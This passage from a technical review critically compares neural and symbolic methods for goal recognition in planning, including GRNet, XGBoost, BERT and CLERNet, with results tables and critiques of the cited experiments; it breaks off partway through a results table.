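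Maynard and colleagues argue that learning habits is a strength, because people usually take the same road even when others are as good or better. That is plausible for a commute, but the paper offers no data on it. Collecting enough training data is also a problem. If the 100 paths were spread evenly, the networks had 20 for each destination. A commuter makes 20 trips to work in a month but might take ten years to make 20 trips to the dentist. Pooling data from many people solves this only if they have the same habits.

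A later paper by the same team, *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020), used 489 paths of real pedestrians from video of a crowded street, 391 for training and 98 for testing. The five goals were a shop and four ways out of the scene. Two networks that received changes in the distance to each goal did better than both a plain LSTM that received only coordinates and Masters and Sardina's shortcut.

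This suggests that pedestrians behave in ways that networks can learn and shortest paths don't capture, but it is weak evidence for personal route habits, because the networks learned from a crowd rather than from one person's repeated trips. They could also learn how common each goal was, and the map extracted from the video may have contained errors that put the shortcut at a disadvantage. With 98 test paths, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

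### Details the 2019 paper leaves open

Maynard and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they don't specify whether they divided the navigation paths or the examples made from them. Each path can produce four examples, one for each percentage. If they divided the examples at random, 99% of the test examples would have had at least one other version of the same path in the training data. Dividing the paths first would have prevented this overlap.

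Maynard and colleagues made shifted copies of short sequences in the other domains, which raises a similar question. If a sequence has three copies, such as AB00, 0AB0 and 00AB, and a random split puts one in the test data, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data.

The kitchen domain has only 75 problems in the main version of the public dataset, so most of its 1,000 or more training examples must be copies or come from a source the paper doesn't describe. Several problems can also come from the same plan, so even if the data were split before copying, problems from one plan might appear in both the training and test sets.

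The paper also gives the dense network five output units in all four of these domains, although it lists six goals for intrusion detection, ten for logistics and 21 for blocks. With 21 equally common goals and only five outputs, accuracy couldn't exceed 24%, far below the range on Duhamel's chart. Five is probably a mistake, or the individual test sets had shorter lists of goals. The chart shows three test sets each for blocks and logistics, but neither the paper nor the thesis explains how they differ.

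The networks' lead may be real, but without exact accuracies or a clear description of the split, nobody can tell how much of it would remain on entirely new plans.

### Decision trees and an LSTM against landmarks

*Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques* (Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru, 2020) describes its test data more fully and reports numerical results. The study, done at J.P. Morgan, compared the landmark recogniser of Pereira and colleagues with two learned methods, an LSTM and XGBoost. XGBoost, which is not a neural network, builds many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The study used 100 trees with up to three questions in a row. Both learned methods received only labels for the observed actions, without the initial state or a domain model.

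Each of four domains had two tests: blocks, logistics, a grid with locked cells and keys, and a new domain about bank customers who save up for purchases. The first test had two goals, one of which was the true goal 80% of the time. The second had five or ten equally common goals and random initial states. The learned methods generally had 10,000 example plans, all from the planner LAMA, with a fifth set aside for validation, but the two-goal logistics test had 2,000. The final comparison used another 100 plans per test.

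The table gives accuracy in percent, first with 10% of the plan visible and then with 70%. The second column gives the accuracy a recogniser would get by always naming the most common goal.

| Test | Most common goal | Landmarks | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2 goals | 80 | 69, 86 | 79, 96 | 79, 79 |
| Logistics, 2 goals | 80 | 68, 81 | 75, 87 | 79, 79 |
| Grid, 2 goals | 80 | 1, 1 | 77, 96 | 78, 98 |
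| Purchases, 2 goals | 80 | – | 100, 100 | 80, 80 |
| Blocks, 5 goals | 20 | 23, 64 | 41, 64 | 12, 78 |
| Logistics, 10 goals | 10 | 10, 69 | 14, 47 | 12, 49 |
| Grid, 10 goals | 10 | 0, 0 | 15, 59 | 5, 21 |
| Purchases, 10 goals | 10 | – | 12, 74 | 10, 9 |

The landmark recogniser has no results for purchases because it can't handle numbers such as account balances. It was also much slower than the two learned methods. It took up to 1,668 seconds in the ten-goal logistics test, apparently for all 100 plans, while neither learned method took more than 0.3 seconds in any test.

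In three of the four two-goal tests, the LSTM did no better than a program that ignores the observations and always names the more common goal. The purchases test makes this especially clear. Whenever the customer's goal was a house, Borrajo and colleagues added a first action, opening a savings account, that never appeared otherwise. XGBoost used this signal and made no mistakes, but the LSTM missed it. (XGBoost's perfect score with 10% of the plan visible also implies that the first action was always included, so the percentages probably refer to the beginning of the plan.)

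An LSTM can certainly learn to detect a single action that reveals the goal, so the training must have gone wrong. Borrajo and colleagues didn't tune the LSTM's settings for each domain, and their learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was ten times that of Maynard and colleagues. These results are therefore weak evidence of what recurrent networks can do.

The landmark recogniser's results on the grid are also misleading. It scored 1%, although random guessing between two goals would score 50%. Borrajo and colleagues explain that the grid has no useful landmarks, but then the goals should tie, which would give 50% if ties were broken at random and 100% if ties counted as correct. The program probably returned no answer, or the scoring counted ties as errors. Either way, the result doesn't show that the learned methods use the evidence better than a symbolic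 method could. A cost-based recogniser would have been a better comparison here.

Blocks is a fairer test. The two goals are towers that differ only in the top block, yet XGBoost reached 92% accuracy with 30% of the plan visible, compared with 76% for landmarks. Early moves of the two possible top blocks might reveal the goal, or XGBoost might have learned a pattern specific to LAMA's plans. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because LAMA also generated all the test plans.

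Landmarks did best in logistics with ten goals. With 70% of the plan visible, they were 20 points ahead of both learned methods. Borrajo and colleagues attribute this to the agent's freedom to deliver packages in almost any order, which makes action patterns hard to learn. Training the LSTM for 50 passes instead of ten left its accuracy at about 47%, and doubling the size of its hidden layer added less than one point.

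Their explanation fits the LSTM better than it fits XGBoost. They say XGBoost treats a plan as a set of actions, so changes in order shouldn't affect it much. Yet its accuracy stayed between 44% and 47% from 30% observability onwards. The missing initial state may matter more. If a package starts at its destination, the plan need not contain any action that moves it. Unlike the landmark recogniser, the learned methods can't check where each package started.

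### A new list of goals means a new network

All the classifiers in these two studies work only for the goals in their training data. Each output unit corresponds to one goal, but the network has no description of that goal. If the third destination on a map changes from the library to the station, the third output will still give the probability of the library. Adding a sixth destination requires a sixth output, whose weights have no useful values until the network has been trained on paths to that destination. XGBoost has the same limit.

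Retraining takes about ten seconds for a single map and about a minute for each of the other domains that Maynard and colleagues used. Getting labelled examples for the new goals is harder. A planner can generate them, but it needs a domain model, and anyone with a domain model can already run a symbolic recogniser on the new list. A fixed list is therefore most practical when the goals rarely change and past behaviour is on record, as with the exits of a building or the three meals in the kitchen domain.

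Changing the output layer doesn't necessarily remove the limit. The LSTM that Amado and colleagues built outputs a grid of 36 zeros and ones instead of having a slot for each goal, so it could in principle describe a goal it has never seen. They tested this on 30 problems in each of five domains, using goals missing from the training data, and the network got none right. Its grids were between 49% and 58% accurate, while random guessing would give about 50%. Training on every possible goal isn't realistic even for the 8-puzzle, which has 362,880 arrangements of its tiles.

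## Training one recurrent network for a whole domain

Chiari and colleagues train their network, GRNet, only once per domain. It has one output per fact instead of one per goal, so it doesn't need retraining when the list of goals changes. Each output stands for a statement such as "C is on B", so training on one goal that contains this fact helps with every other goal that contains it. The LSTM of Amado and colleagues didn't need a fixed list of goals either, but its outputs were the cells of a compressed picture, which don't correspond to separate facts.

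### From action names to a goal

GRNet's only input is the names of the observed actions, in order. In the blocks domain, with up to 22 blocks, it chooses a goal as follows:

1. Replace each action with its embedding, a list of 119 numbers that represents the action. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights.
2. Feed the embeddings one at a time into an LSTM with 354 units, which produces an output vector h_t after each action.
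3. Give each action an attention weight α_t. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the LSTM's outputs. The weighted sum c = Σ α_t h_t represents the whole record.
4. Apply a dense layer with sigmoid outputs to c, which gives each of the 506 facts a score between 0 and 1.
5. Add up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal, and return the goal with the highest total.

The layer sizes come from Chiari's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition*. Attention lets an early action contribute directly to c, even if later actions have displaced most of its trace in the LSTM. Only step 5 uses the list of candidate goals, so the network gives the same 506 scores for any list.

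Chiari and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that picks up C, stacks it on B and picks up F. Goal 1 is C on B and F on C. Goal 2 is H on F and G on H. They suppose that the network gives these scores:

| Fact | Part of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C is on B | goal 1 | 1.000 |
| F is on C | goal 1 | 0.017 |
| H is on F | goal 2 | 0.003 |
| G is on H | goal 2 | 0.000 |

The totals are 1.017 for goal 1 and 0.003 for goal 2, so GRNet returns goal 1. The score for "F is on C" is very low, although the agent is holding F at the end. Anyone who had seen the two goals would expect F to go on C next, but the network doesn't take the goals as input, and F could go on any clear block. This mistake doesn't change the result here because one confident prediction is enough to separate the goals.

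### Why facts make better outputs than goals

Twenty-two blocks can form 3,160,080 different five-block towers. A network with one output per goal would need over three million outputs and training examples for each. GRNet covers these towers with 462 outputs, one for each way of putting one block on another. It can rank a tower that never occurred in training, provided that the training goals included the tower's individual facts.

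However, each total is a sum of scores that are never negative, so a goal that contains all the facts of another goal can't score lower than it. If the list above also included "C is on B" as a goal by itself, goal 1 would outscore it by 1.017 to 1.000, and no further observation could reverse the order.

A sum also lets one strong prediction make up for a very weak one. Two facts with scores of 0.9 and 0.01 beat two facts with scores of 0.4 each, even though the network rates one fact in the first pair as almost certainly false. Multiplying the scores would reverse the ranking, with 0.009 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

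Addition tolerates missed facts better, and the network misses many. In *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Olivato, Chiari and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GRNet on the Depots domain. One version was only about 20% accurate on the facts that belonged to the goal, yet it picked the right goal in 75% of problems when half the plan was visible. They note that the candidate goals usually have no facts in common, so a few correct facts are enough.

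### Training and test data

The training examples come from LPG's plans for randomly generated problems. Chiari and colleagues kept a random 30% to 70% of each plan's actions, in order, and paired them with the problem's goal, which gave 55,000 pairs per domain. They used a fifth of the pairs to choose the layer sizes and other settings, and trained the network on the rest.

Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which treats every fact as a separate yes-or-no question:

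L = −Σ_j [y_j ln ŷ_j + (1 − y_j) ln(1 − ŷ_j)]

Here y_j is 1 if fact j belongs to the goal and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_j is the network's score for that fact. If goal 1 is the true goal in the example above, the four facts have a total error of 4.08. The low score for "F is on C" accounts for 4.07 of that, so training would change that score most.

The tests cover six domains. The last column gives the number of candidate goals in each problem.

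| Domain | The agent's task | Possible actions | Possible facts | Facts in a goal | Candidate goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Build towers | 968 | 506 | 4–16 | 19–21 |
| Depots | Move crates with trucks and hoists | 13,050 | 150 | 2–8 | 7–10 |
| Driverlog | Deliver packages and get drivers and trucks to their destinations | 4,860 | 156 | 4–11 | 6–10 |
| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | 15,154 | 154 | 2–4 | 10–12 |
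| Satellite | Take images and send them to Earth | 33,225 | 629 | 4–9 | 6–8 |
| Zenotravel | Fly passengers between cities | 23,724 | 66 | 5–9 | 6–11 |

The two published versions of the results use different test plans. In the 2022 preprint, half the test plans came from LPG and half from LAMA. For the 2023 conference paper, Chiari and colleagues generated new test plans with LAMA only and added them to the public problems of Pereira and colleagues. In four of the domains, this raised the number of problems from 84 to 1,000.

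### Accuracy against landmarks

The table shows the conference paper's results. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the landmark recogniser, then of GRNet. A tie among k goals earns 1/k credit.

| Domain | 10% of plan | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20, 23 | 39, 52 | 53, 71 | 72, 85 | 89, 92 |
| Depots | 25, 33 | 48, 60 | 66, 75 | 79, 85 | 93, 92 |
| Driverlog | 25, 40 | 41, 65 | 59, 78 | 76, 86 | 90, 91 |
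| Logistics | 27, 39 | 56, 69 | 74, 80 | 85, 89 | 90, 94 |
| Satellite | 41, 46 | 74, 75 | 84, 88 | 92, 96 | 96, 99 |
| Zenotravel | 28, 48 | 50, 77 | 70, 89 | 88, 97 | 99, 99 |

GRNet's average lead is 10 points when 10% of the plan is visible, 15 points at 30%, and less than 2 points when the whole plan is visible. It is also faster, averaging 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16.

Chiari and colleagues reported similar figures in the preprint. With 30% of the plan visible, GRNet scored 53.4% against the landmark recogniser's 38.9% in blocks, 77.0% against 47.9% in Zenotravel, and 71.9% against 69.0% in Satellite. In this version, they gave the landmark recogniser full credit whenever the set of goals it returned contained the true one.

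The conference paper separately reports accuracy with full credit for ties. At 30% observability, full credit raises the landmark recogniser's accuracy by less than two percentage points in five of the domains. In Satellite, it raises accuracy from 74.0% to 78.4%, above GRNet's 75.1%. GRNet almost never has ties, so its figures hardly change.

GRNet also does well when both recognisers return several goals. When 30% of a blocks plan is visible and the thresholds are set suitably, both return about three goals on average. GRNet's set contains the true goal 87% of the time, compared with 63% for the landmark recogniser's.

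GRNet's lead is smaller on the original public problems, for which Chiari's thesis gives separate results. At 30% observability, the lead averages 8 points instead of 15, and landmarks are slightly ahead in blocks (50% to 49%) and Satellite (66% to 64%). With 70% of a Satellite plan visible, landmarks lead 93% to 85%, which the thesis attributes to problems with very similar candidate goals.

Most of the domains have only 84 of these problems at each level of partial observation, so chance could explain part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Chiari and colleagues generated the added problems in the same way as the training data, apart from the choice of planner, so they may resemble the training data more closely than problems that other researchers wrote.

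Pereira and colleagues ran a stronger symbolic method, the relaxed-plan version of Ramírez and Geffner's, on the same public blocks problems, so the results can be compared. Each table cell gives how often the returned set of goals contained the true one, then the average number of goals in the set.

| Plan observed | Relaxed plans | GRNet, θ = 0.1 | GRNet, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87%, 7.8 | 51%, 2.8 | 59%, 3.8 |
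| 30% | 87%, 3.6 | 76%, 2.1 | 86%, 2.7 |
| 50% | 98%, 2.6 | 88%, 1.8 | 93%, 2.6 |
| 70% | 98%, 1.8 | 97%, 1.7 | 98%, 2.1 |

At 30% observability, GRNet finds the true goal almost as often as the relaxed-plan method and returns fewer goals. At 50%, the relaxed-plan method finds the true goal more often, with sets of the same size. In this domain, GRNet is clearly better than the landmark method but only about as accurate as the relaxed-plan method, a symbolic method that takes a few seconds per problem.

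GRNet also makes errors on complete plans, picking the wrong goal in 1% to 9% of problems, depending on the domain. A program with the domain model and the initial state could work out the final state and rule out every goal which that state doesn't satisfy. GRNet has neither the model nor the initial state, and its training records never contained more than 70% of a plan.

### Goals that resemble each other

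To test how similar goals affect accuracy, Chiari and colleagues defined a goal's recognisability. Each fact in the goal counts as 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that contain it, and the recognisability R(G) is the sum:

R(G) = Σ_{f∈G} 1 / (number of candidate goals that contain f)

Suppose the candidates are {a, b, c}, {a, e, f} and {g, h, i}, and the first is the true goal. Two goals share a, and no other goal contains b or c, so R is 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. If the candidates are instead {a, b, c}, {a, b, x} and {a, b, y}, R is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1, or about 1.67. Chiari and colleagues rescale R so that it is 0 when all candidates share every fact and 1 when the true goal shares none. The two examples then score 0.75 and 0.33.

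One GRNet experiment used nine classes of 100 Zenotravel problems, grouped by how recognisable their goals were, with rescaled scores from 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1. GRNet was more accurate for goals that were easier to recognise, especially with only 30% of the plan visible. The landmark recogniser's accuracy varied less between classes, but GRNet was more accurate in all of them. This result may not hold in other domains, because Zenotravel is where GRNet has its largest lead at 30% observability. In Satellite, the landmark recogniser was more accurate on the public problems, apparently because the goals were similar to one another.

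Recognisability also measures only the overlap between goals, and goals with no facts in common can still require similar plans. The two goals in the four-block example share no facts and get the highest possible score, yet four of the agent's six actions fit both.

### How many examples are enough

Chiari and colleagues also trained GRNet on different amounts of Satellite data. With a fifth of the examples (11,000), accuracy was below 40% whether GRNet was given 30%, 50% or 70% of the plan. Accuracy passed 60% with three fifths of the examples, and doubling the full training set improved it only slightly. The landmark recogniser needs no training examples and scores 74%, 84% and 92% at these three levels, so it is much more accurate than a poorly trained GRNet.

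Satellite has 33,225 possible actions, so each one is rare in the training data. A plan has about 17 actions on average, so a training record with half of them has eight or nine. Across 55,000 records, each action occurs about 14 times on average, or about three times with a fifth of the data. The same calculation for blocks gives about 1,100 occurrences per action. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because GRNet is very accurate in Zenotravel, where each action occurs only about 26 times. This may be because it has only 66 facts to predict there.

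Olivato and colleagues tried to reduce the need for data by changing the loss function. They had noticed that accuracy on facts stays near zero for roughly the first five to ten passes through the data, and for longer when the training set is smaller. A typical blocks goal contains about ten of the 506 facts, so a network can get a fairly low error by scoring every fact near zero.

Goals with many facts also dominate this early phase. Suppose every fact has a score of 0.02, which is about the share of facts that belong to a goal. The error is then 25.8 for a goal with four facts and 72.5 for a goal with 16, so the longer goal has more influence on the weights. Olivato and colleagues divide the error by the number of facts in the goal:

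L_TFS = L_BCE / (Σ_j y_j + ε)

L_BCE is the ordinary binary cross-entropy, TFS stands for "true facts sum", and ε = 10⁻⁷ prevents division by zero. The two errors become 6.4 and 4.5. The balance between true and false facts within a single example stays the same, so the new loss only addresses the dominance of long goals.

The table shows accuracy with 30% of the plan visible, first for ordinary training and then for the new loss. The last column gives Chiari and colleagues' result for ordinary training on all the data.

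| Domain | 70% of the data | 80% | 90% | All, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 49, 62 | 53, 60 | 47, 48 | 52 |
| Depots | 59, 59 | 60, 61 | 59, 60 | 60 |
| Driverlog | 55, 55 | 53, 56 | 52, 57 | 65 |
| Logistics | 21, 60 | 61, 62 | 60, 59 | 69 |
| Satellite | 59, 62 | 63, 65 | 64, 71 | 75 |
| Zenotravel | 77, 77 | 75, 77 | 71, 75 | 77 |

The largest gain is in Logistics with 70% of the training data, where ordinary training reached only 21.0% and the new loss reached 59.5%. With 70% of the plan visible, the gap was wider, at 26% and 86%. Ordinary training worked well with 80% of the data, so this looks more like a failed training run than a real minimum amount of data. Training stops when the error on the validation data no longer falls, and it may have stopped during the slow early phase.

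Without that case, the average gain is about three points. The new loss is better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, which suggests that it helps, but chance differences between training runs seem to be larger than three points. In blocks, accuracy with the new loss fell from 62% with 70% of the data to 48% with 90%, a drop that extra data should not cause. Ordinary training also became less accurate in Zenotravel as the data grew. Several runs per setting would give a better estimate of the gain.

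The new loss usually shortened training too. In Depots with 80% of the data, accuracy on facts reached 20% after about 12 passes instead of 22. With 70% of the data, however, ordinary training improved sooner.

### More information about the world

GRNet's main restriction is its fixed vocabulary of actions and facts, which comes from the training data. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this restriction. Chiari and colleagues suggest matching the objects in a new problem to objects from the training problems. This would help if a block had an unfamiliar name, but not if there were more blocks than the network allows.

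Two later versions keep the output for each fact but give the network more information about the world. In *Goal Recognition with Deep Learning and Embedded Representation of State Traces*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues replaced the observed actions with observed states. They write each state as a list of zeros and ones, one for each possible fact. They then compress this list to 70 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. An LSTM with attention processes the sequence of compressed states.

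They trained this network in two ways. In separate training, the autoencoder stays fixed while the LSTM learns to recognise goals. In combined training, the autoencoder's weights keep changing along with the LSTM's. The table gives accuracy in percent when 30%, 50% and 70% of the states or actions are visible.

| Network | Depots | Zenotravel |
|---|---|---|
| GRNet, from actions | 61, 76, 86 | 77, 90, 96 |
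| States, separate training | 87, 94, 96 | 85, 89, 92 |
| States, combined training | 90, 95, 98 | 95, 98, 99 |

Combined training on states is much more accurate when little of the plan is visible. This is expected, since a single state shows every goal fact the agent has achieved so far, while an action shows only one step. But the comparison with GRNet isn't exact. Chiari and colleagues removed the last five states of each plan from the test data because these states revealed too much, but GRNet's figures are identical to those in the 2022 preprint, which predates this change. If GRNet was tested with the final actions included, it had an advantage, and the benefit of states is even larger than the table shows.

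The other version uses BERT, a type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *A Preliminary Study on BERT applied to Automated Planning*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues treated plans as sentences and trained a single model on 520,000 plans from three domains. Training took almost 130 hours on two graphics processors. When they hid 10% of the actions in new plans, the model filled in 71% of them correctly, choosing from more than 40,000 possible actions. With half the actions hidden, this fell to 33%.

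For goal recognition, Chiari's thesis uses a separate BERT model for each domain and splits each action into parts, so that Stack A B becomes "Stack", "Block A" and "Block B". In the blocks domain, this reduces the vocabulary from 968 actions to 40 items. The model first learns to fill in gaps in 154,000 to 252,000 plans, depending on the domain. It then learns to predict goal facts from another 25,000 records with missing actions. Unlike GRNet, it also receives the initial state.

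| Domain | 30% of plan: GRNet | 30%: BERT | 70%: GRNet | 70%: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 56 | 85 | 90 |
| Depots | 60 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Driverlog | 65 | 75 | 86 | 97 |
| Logistics | 69 | 67 | 89 | 91 |
| Satellite | 75 | 72 | 96 | 92 |
| Zenotravel | 77 | 81 | 97 | 100 |

*Deep Learning approaches to Goal Recognition* (Serina, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, reports average gains of 8% in Depots, 9% in Driverlog and 4% in Zenotravel. It gives no figure for Satellite, where the thesis's results show that BERT is less accurate than GRNet at every level of observability. The thesis suggests that this is because Satellite has fewer training plans and its plans are shorter.

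It's unclear how much of BERT's advantage comes from its design. It was also trained on several times as many plans as GRNet, and its access to the initial state may explain much of the gain in transport domains, where that state shows which packages or passengers still need to move. Training GRNet with the initial state as an extra input would help separate these effects. Anyone trying the BERT approach can skip the most demanding step for at least one domain, since Hugging Face's *BERT for Automated Planning (Zenotravel)* offers a model already trained to fill in missing parts of plans.

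## Recognising the goal while the agent is still acting

GRNet processes the observed actions once, after the agent has finished. That is too late for a robot helping with the task or a system trying to stop an intruder. In online goal recognition, the recogniser must infer the agent's goal after every action, without knowing how many actions remain. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) defines this as a series of ordinary recognition problems, one for each time step. A plan with 20 actions therefore requires solving 20 problems, and each answer is less useful if the agent acts again before the recogniser produces it.

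### Scoring a series of answers

Vered, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks*, introduced the two standard measures of online accuracy. Ranked first is the share of steps at which the recogniser ranks the true goal first. Convergence counts such a step only if the recogniser is also right at every later step. Serina and colleagues illustrate both with the four-block plan, where goal 1 is the true goal:

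| Actions seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | goal 1 | goal 2 | goal 2 | goal 1 | goal 1 | goal 1 | |
| Ranked first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| Convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/6 |

The gap between the two scores is the share of steps at which the recogniser had the right goal but later dropped it.

Even a perfect recogniser may score below 100% on both measures. In this plan, it has to guess at first because the first three actions don't distinguish the goals. If it picks a goal at random and keeps it until Stack B A reveals the right one, it averages 75% on both measures. If it guesses afresh after each action, it still averages 75% for ranked first, but 65% for convergence, so convergence partly rewards consistent guessing. Giving full credit for ties would raise both scores to 100%, but Serina and colleagues don't specify how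 they scored ties.

Both measures also ignore confidence. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested recognisers on recordings of cars at roundabouts, where a car's path may not reveal its exit until it turns off. A recurrent classifier ranked the true exit first at 63.4% of steps, and a particle filter, which simulates many possible movements and keeps those that match the observations, did so at 62.7%. But the classifier made far more confident mistakes, in which a wrong exit was given a probability of at least 0.92. The paper reports these at 48.4% of steps for the classifier and 24.7% for the filter. The first figure can't be a share of all steps, because the classifier was wrong at only 36.6% of them. It is probably a share of the wrong answers, which would still mean that the classifier's mistakes were about twice as likely to be confident as the filter's.

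### Planning again after every action

Vered and colleagues start from a method called goal mirroring, which adapts Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison to online use:

1. Before the agent acts, compute the cheapest plan for each goal, called the ideal plan.
2. After each observation, plan from the agent's current state to each goal.
3. Join the observed behaviour to this new plan, and divide the cost of the ideal plan by the cost of the joined plan.
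4. Divide each goal's ratio by the sum of all the ratios to get a probability.

In the four-block example, both ideal plans cost 6:

| Last action seen | Joined plan, goal 1 | Joined plan, goal 2 | Ratios | Probability of goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Up B | 6 | 6 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stack B A | 6 | 8 | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Pick-Up D | 6 | 10 | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Stack D C | 6 | 12 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.67 |

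The ranking is right from the fourth action onwards, but the probabilities are very conservative. Goal 1 gets only 0.67 even after the agent has achieved it, while Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives it 0.88 two actions earlier.

Goal mirroring is slow because after every action the planner has to search again from the new state for every goal. According to *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, the method needs (|O| + 1) × |G| planner calls for |O| observations and |G| goals. That is 14 calls for the four-block plan and 420 for a plan with 20 actions and 20 candidate goals.

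Vered and colleagues reduce the number of calls with landmarks. Their program computes each goal's landmarks once, then drops a goal when the agent has reached and passed the last landmark before it. The planner runs only for the remaining goals. They also tested landmark scoring alone, without a planner. The table gives the ranked-first score in percent and the time per problem for some of their domains:

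| Domain (average number of goals) | Planner only | Planner and landmarks | Landmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry (7.5) | 59.2, 55 s | 82.4, 8.0 s | 72.5, 0.1 s |
| Logistics (10.4) | 26.9, 54 s | 49.1, 14 s | 40.5, 0.6 s |
| Satellite (6.4) | 36.1, 94 s | 72.8, 5.2 s | 64.4, 1.1 s |
| Blocks (20.2) | timed out | timed out | 38.1, 0.3 s |

Dropping goals made the recogniser faster and more accurate, even though it sometimes dropped the true goal. In Logistics, the true goal remained a candidate at only 62% of steps, compared with 95% for the planner alone. Accuracy may have improved because the planner, JavaFF, doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, so its cost ratios can favour the wrong goal. Having fewer goals left reduces the chances of such an error.

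Another way to save time is to do all the planning before the agent starts. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* stores up to 15 plans per goal as sequences of states. After each action, it counts the facts that differ between the observed state and each stored plan's state at the same step, and favours goals whose plans differ least. In tests on discrete planning domains, the method took 0.064 seconds per problem while the agent was acting, after 34 seconds of preparation. Goal mirroring took 80 seconds, or 12.5 with landmarks. For all three methods, 47% to 49% of the returned goals were correct.

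The preparation requires knowing the initial state and the candidate goals in advance, but when these are known, a symbolic recogniser can also answer in milliseconds. Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, later replaced the count of differing facts with a fixed-length numerical summary of the whole path so far. This raised the share of correct goals from 49% to 52%, a small gain given the variation between domains, and increased recognition time to 10 seconds.

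### A label for every action

Serina and colleagues built CLERNet (Causal Link Enhanced Recurrent Network) on the same kind of LSTM as GRNet. To use GRNet online, they reran it on a longer record after each action. CLERNet instead reads each action once and immediately scores every fact that could belong to a goal, using a single output layer with the same weights at every step.

A network that predicts the goal after every action needs a training label for every action. Serina and colleagues report that the simplest choice, repeating the full goal each time, wasn't effective. Someone who sees the agent pick up B learns a lot about whether B will end up on A, but very little about D. Serina and colleagues therefore label each action with only the goal facts it helps to achieve, which they find through causal links. A causal link runs from one action to a later one if the earlier action makes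 a fact true, the later action needs that fact, and no action in between makes it false.

The labelling works backwards from the end of the plan. An action that achieves a goal fact gets that fact as its label. Any other action takes its label from the later actions that it supports. Under the Cumulative rule, it takes the labels of all of them, and under the Proximity rule only the label of the nearest. In the four-block plan, the rules differ for just one action:

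| Action | What it makes possible | Cumulative label | Proximity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A C | Put-Down A (hand holds A); Stack D C (C is clear) | B on A, D on C | B on A |
| Put-Down A | Pick-Up B (hand is empty); Stack B A (A is clear) | B on A | B on A |
| Pick-Up B | Stack B A (hand holds B) | B on A | B on A |
| Stack B A | the goal fact B on A | B on A | B on A |
| Pick-Up D | Stack D C (hand holds D) | D on C | D on C |
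| Stack D C | the goal fact D on C | D on C | D on C |

The labels depend on the order in which the agent works. In the other shortest plan for goal 1, the agent builds the tower on C first, so Pick-Up D follows Put-Down A. The Proximity rule then labels both Unstack A C and Put-Down A with "D on C" instead of "B on A". Since the network's input doesn't include later actions, it is trained on conflicting labels for the same two opening actions, and at best it can give both facts a middling score. This seems reasonable, because those two actions are the same whichever tower the agent builds first.

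The Cumulative rule has a different weakness in the blocks domain. Every pick-up needs an empty hand, which the previous put-down or stack provides, so causal links connect most actions to the next one and labels can spread far back through the plan. Serina and colleagues suggest that Proximity does better there because of the large number of these links.

### Correcting early mistakes

CLERNet's training uses planning knowledge only through these labels. At recognition time, a fixed procedure with no trained weights combines the network's scores with the initial state and a list of mutually exclusive facts, which can't be true together:

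1. Start a running total for each possible goal fact, at 0.1 if the fact holds in the initial state and at 0 otherwise.
2. After each action, take every fact that the network scores above 0.4 as predicted. Reset to zero the total of any fact that excludes a predicted one, unless the network predicts that fact too.
3. Ignore scores below 0.05, and add the rest to the totals.
4. Choose the candidate goal with the highest sum, as GRNet does.

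Suppose that after three actions, each of the four facts in the two goals has a total score of 0.2, so the goals tie at 0.4. Stack B A then adds 0.9 to "B is on A" and almost nothing to the other facts. Goal 2 needs D on A and B on C, which are both impossible while B is on A, so the totals for those two facts drop to zero. Goal 1 now has 1.3 and goal 2 has 0.

The reset lets a later prediction overrule earlier ones, which makes sense because the later one draws on more actions. But a single false prediction above 0.4 can also erase several steps of correct evidence. The small bonus for initial facts helps with goals that are already partly satisfied, which may not be clear from the actions alone.

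Serina and colleagues also tested CLERNet without these additions. With Proximity labels, the two additions together raised the ranked-first rate from 45.8% to 50.6% in Depots and from 72.1% to 75.4% in Zenotravel, but made almost no difference in Blocks, Logistics or Satellite. Averaged over the six domains, they added about 1.5 points to both measures. Most of CLERNet's convergence advantage over GRNet remains without them, so it must come from the scores after each action, the way the totals accumulate, or the causal-link labels. We can't tell how much the labels contribute without figures for a version trained on the full goal at every step.

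### Results on six domains

Serina and colleagues took their training and test plans from the earlier work on GRNet. Each cell gives the ranked-first percentage, followed by the convergence percentage. The last row gives the published averages, which are slightly higher than the simple averages of the rows above.

| Domain | Symbolic | GRNet | CLERNet, Cumulative | CLERNet, Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
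| Blocks | 38.9, 36.3 | 41.5, 36.4 | 43.6, 40.6 | 46.6, 44.2 |
| Depots | 46.6, 44.9 | 47.3, 40.6 | 49.1, 42.6 | 50.6, 44.7 |
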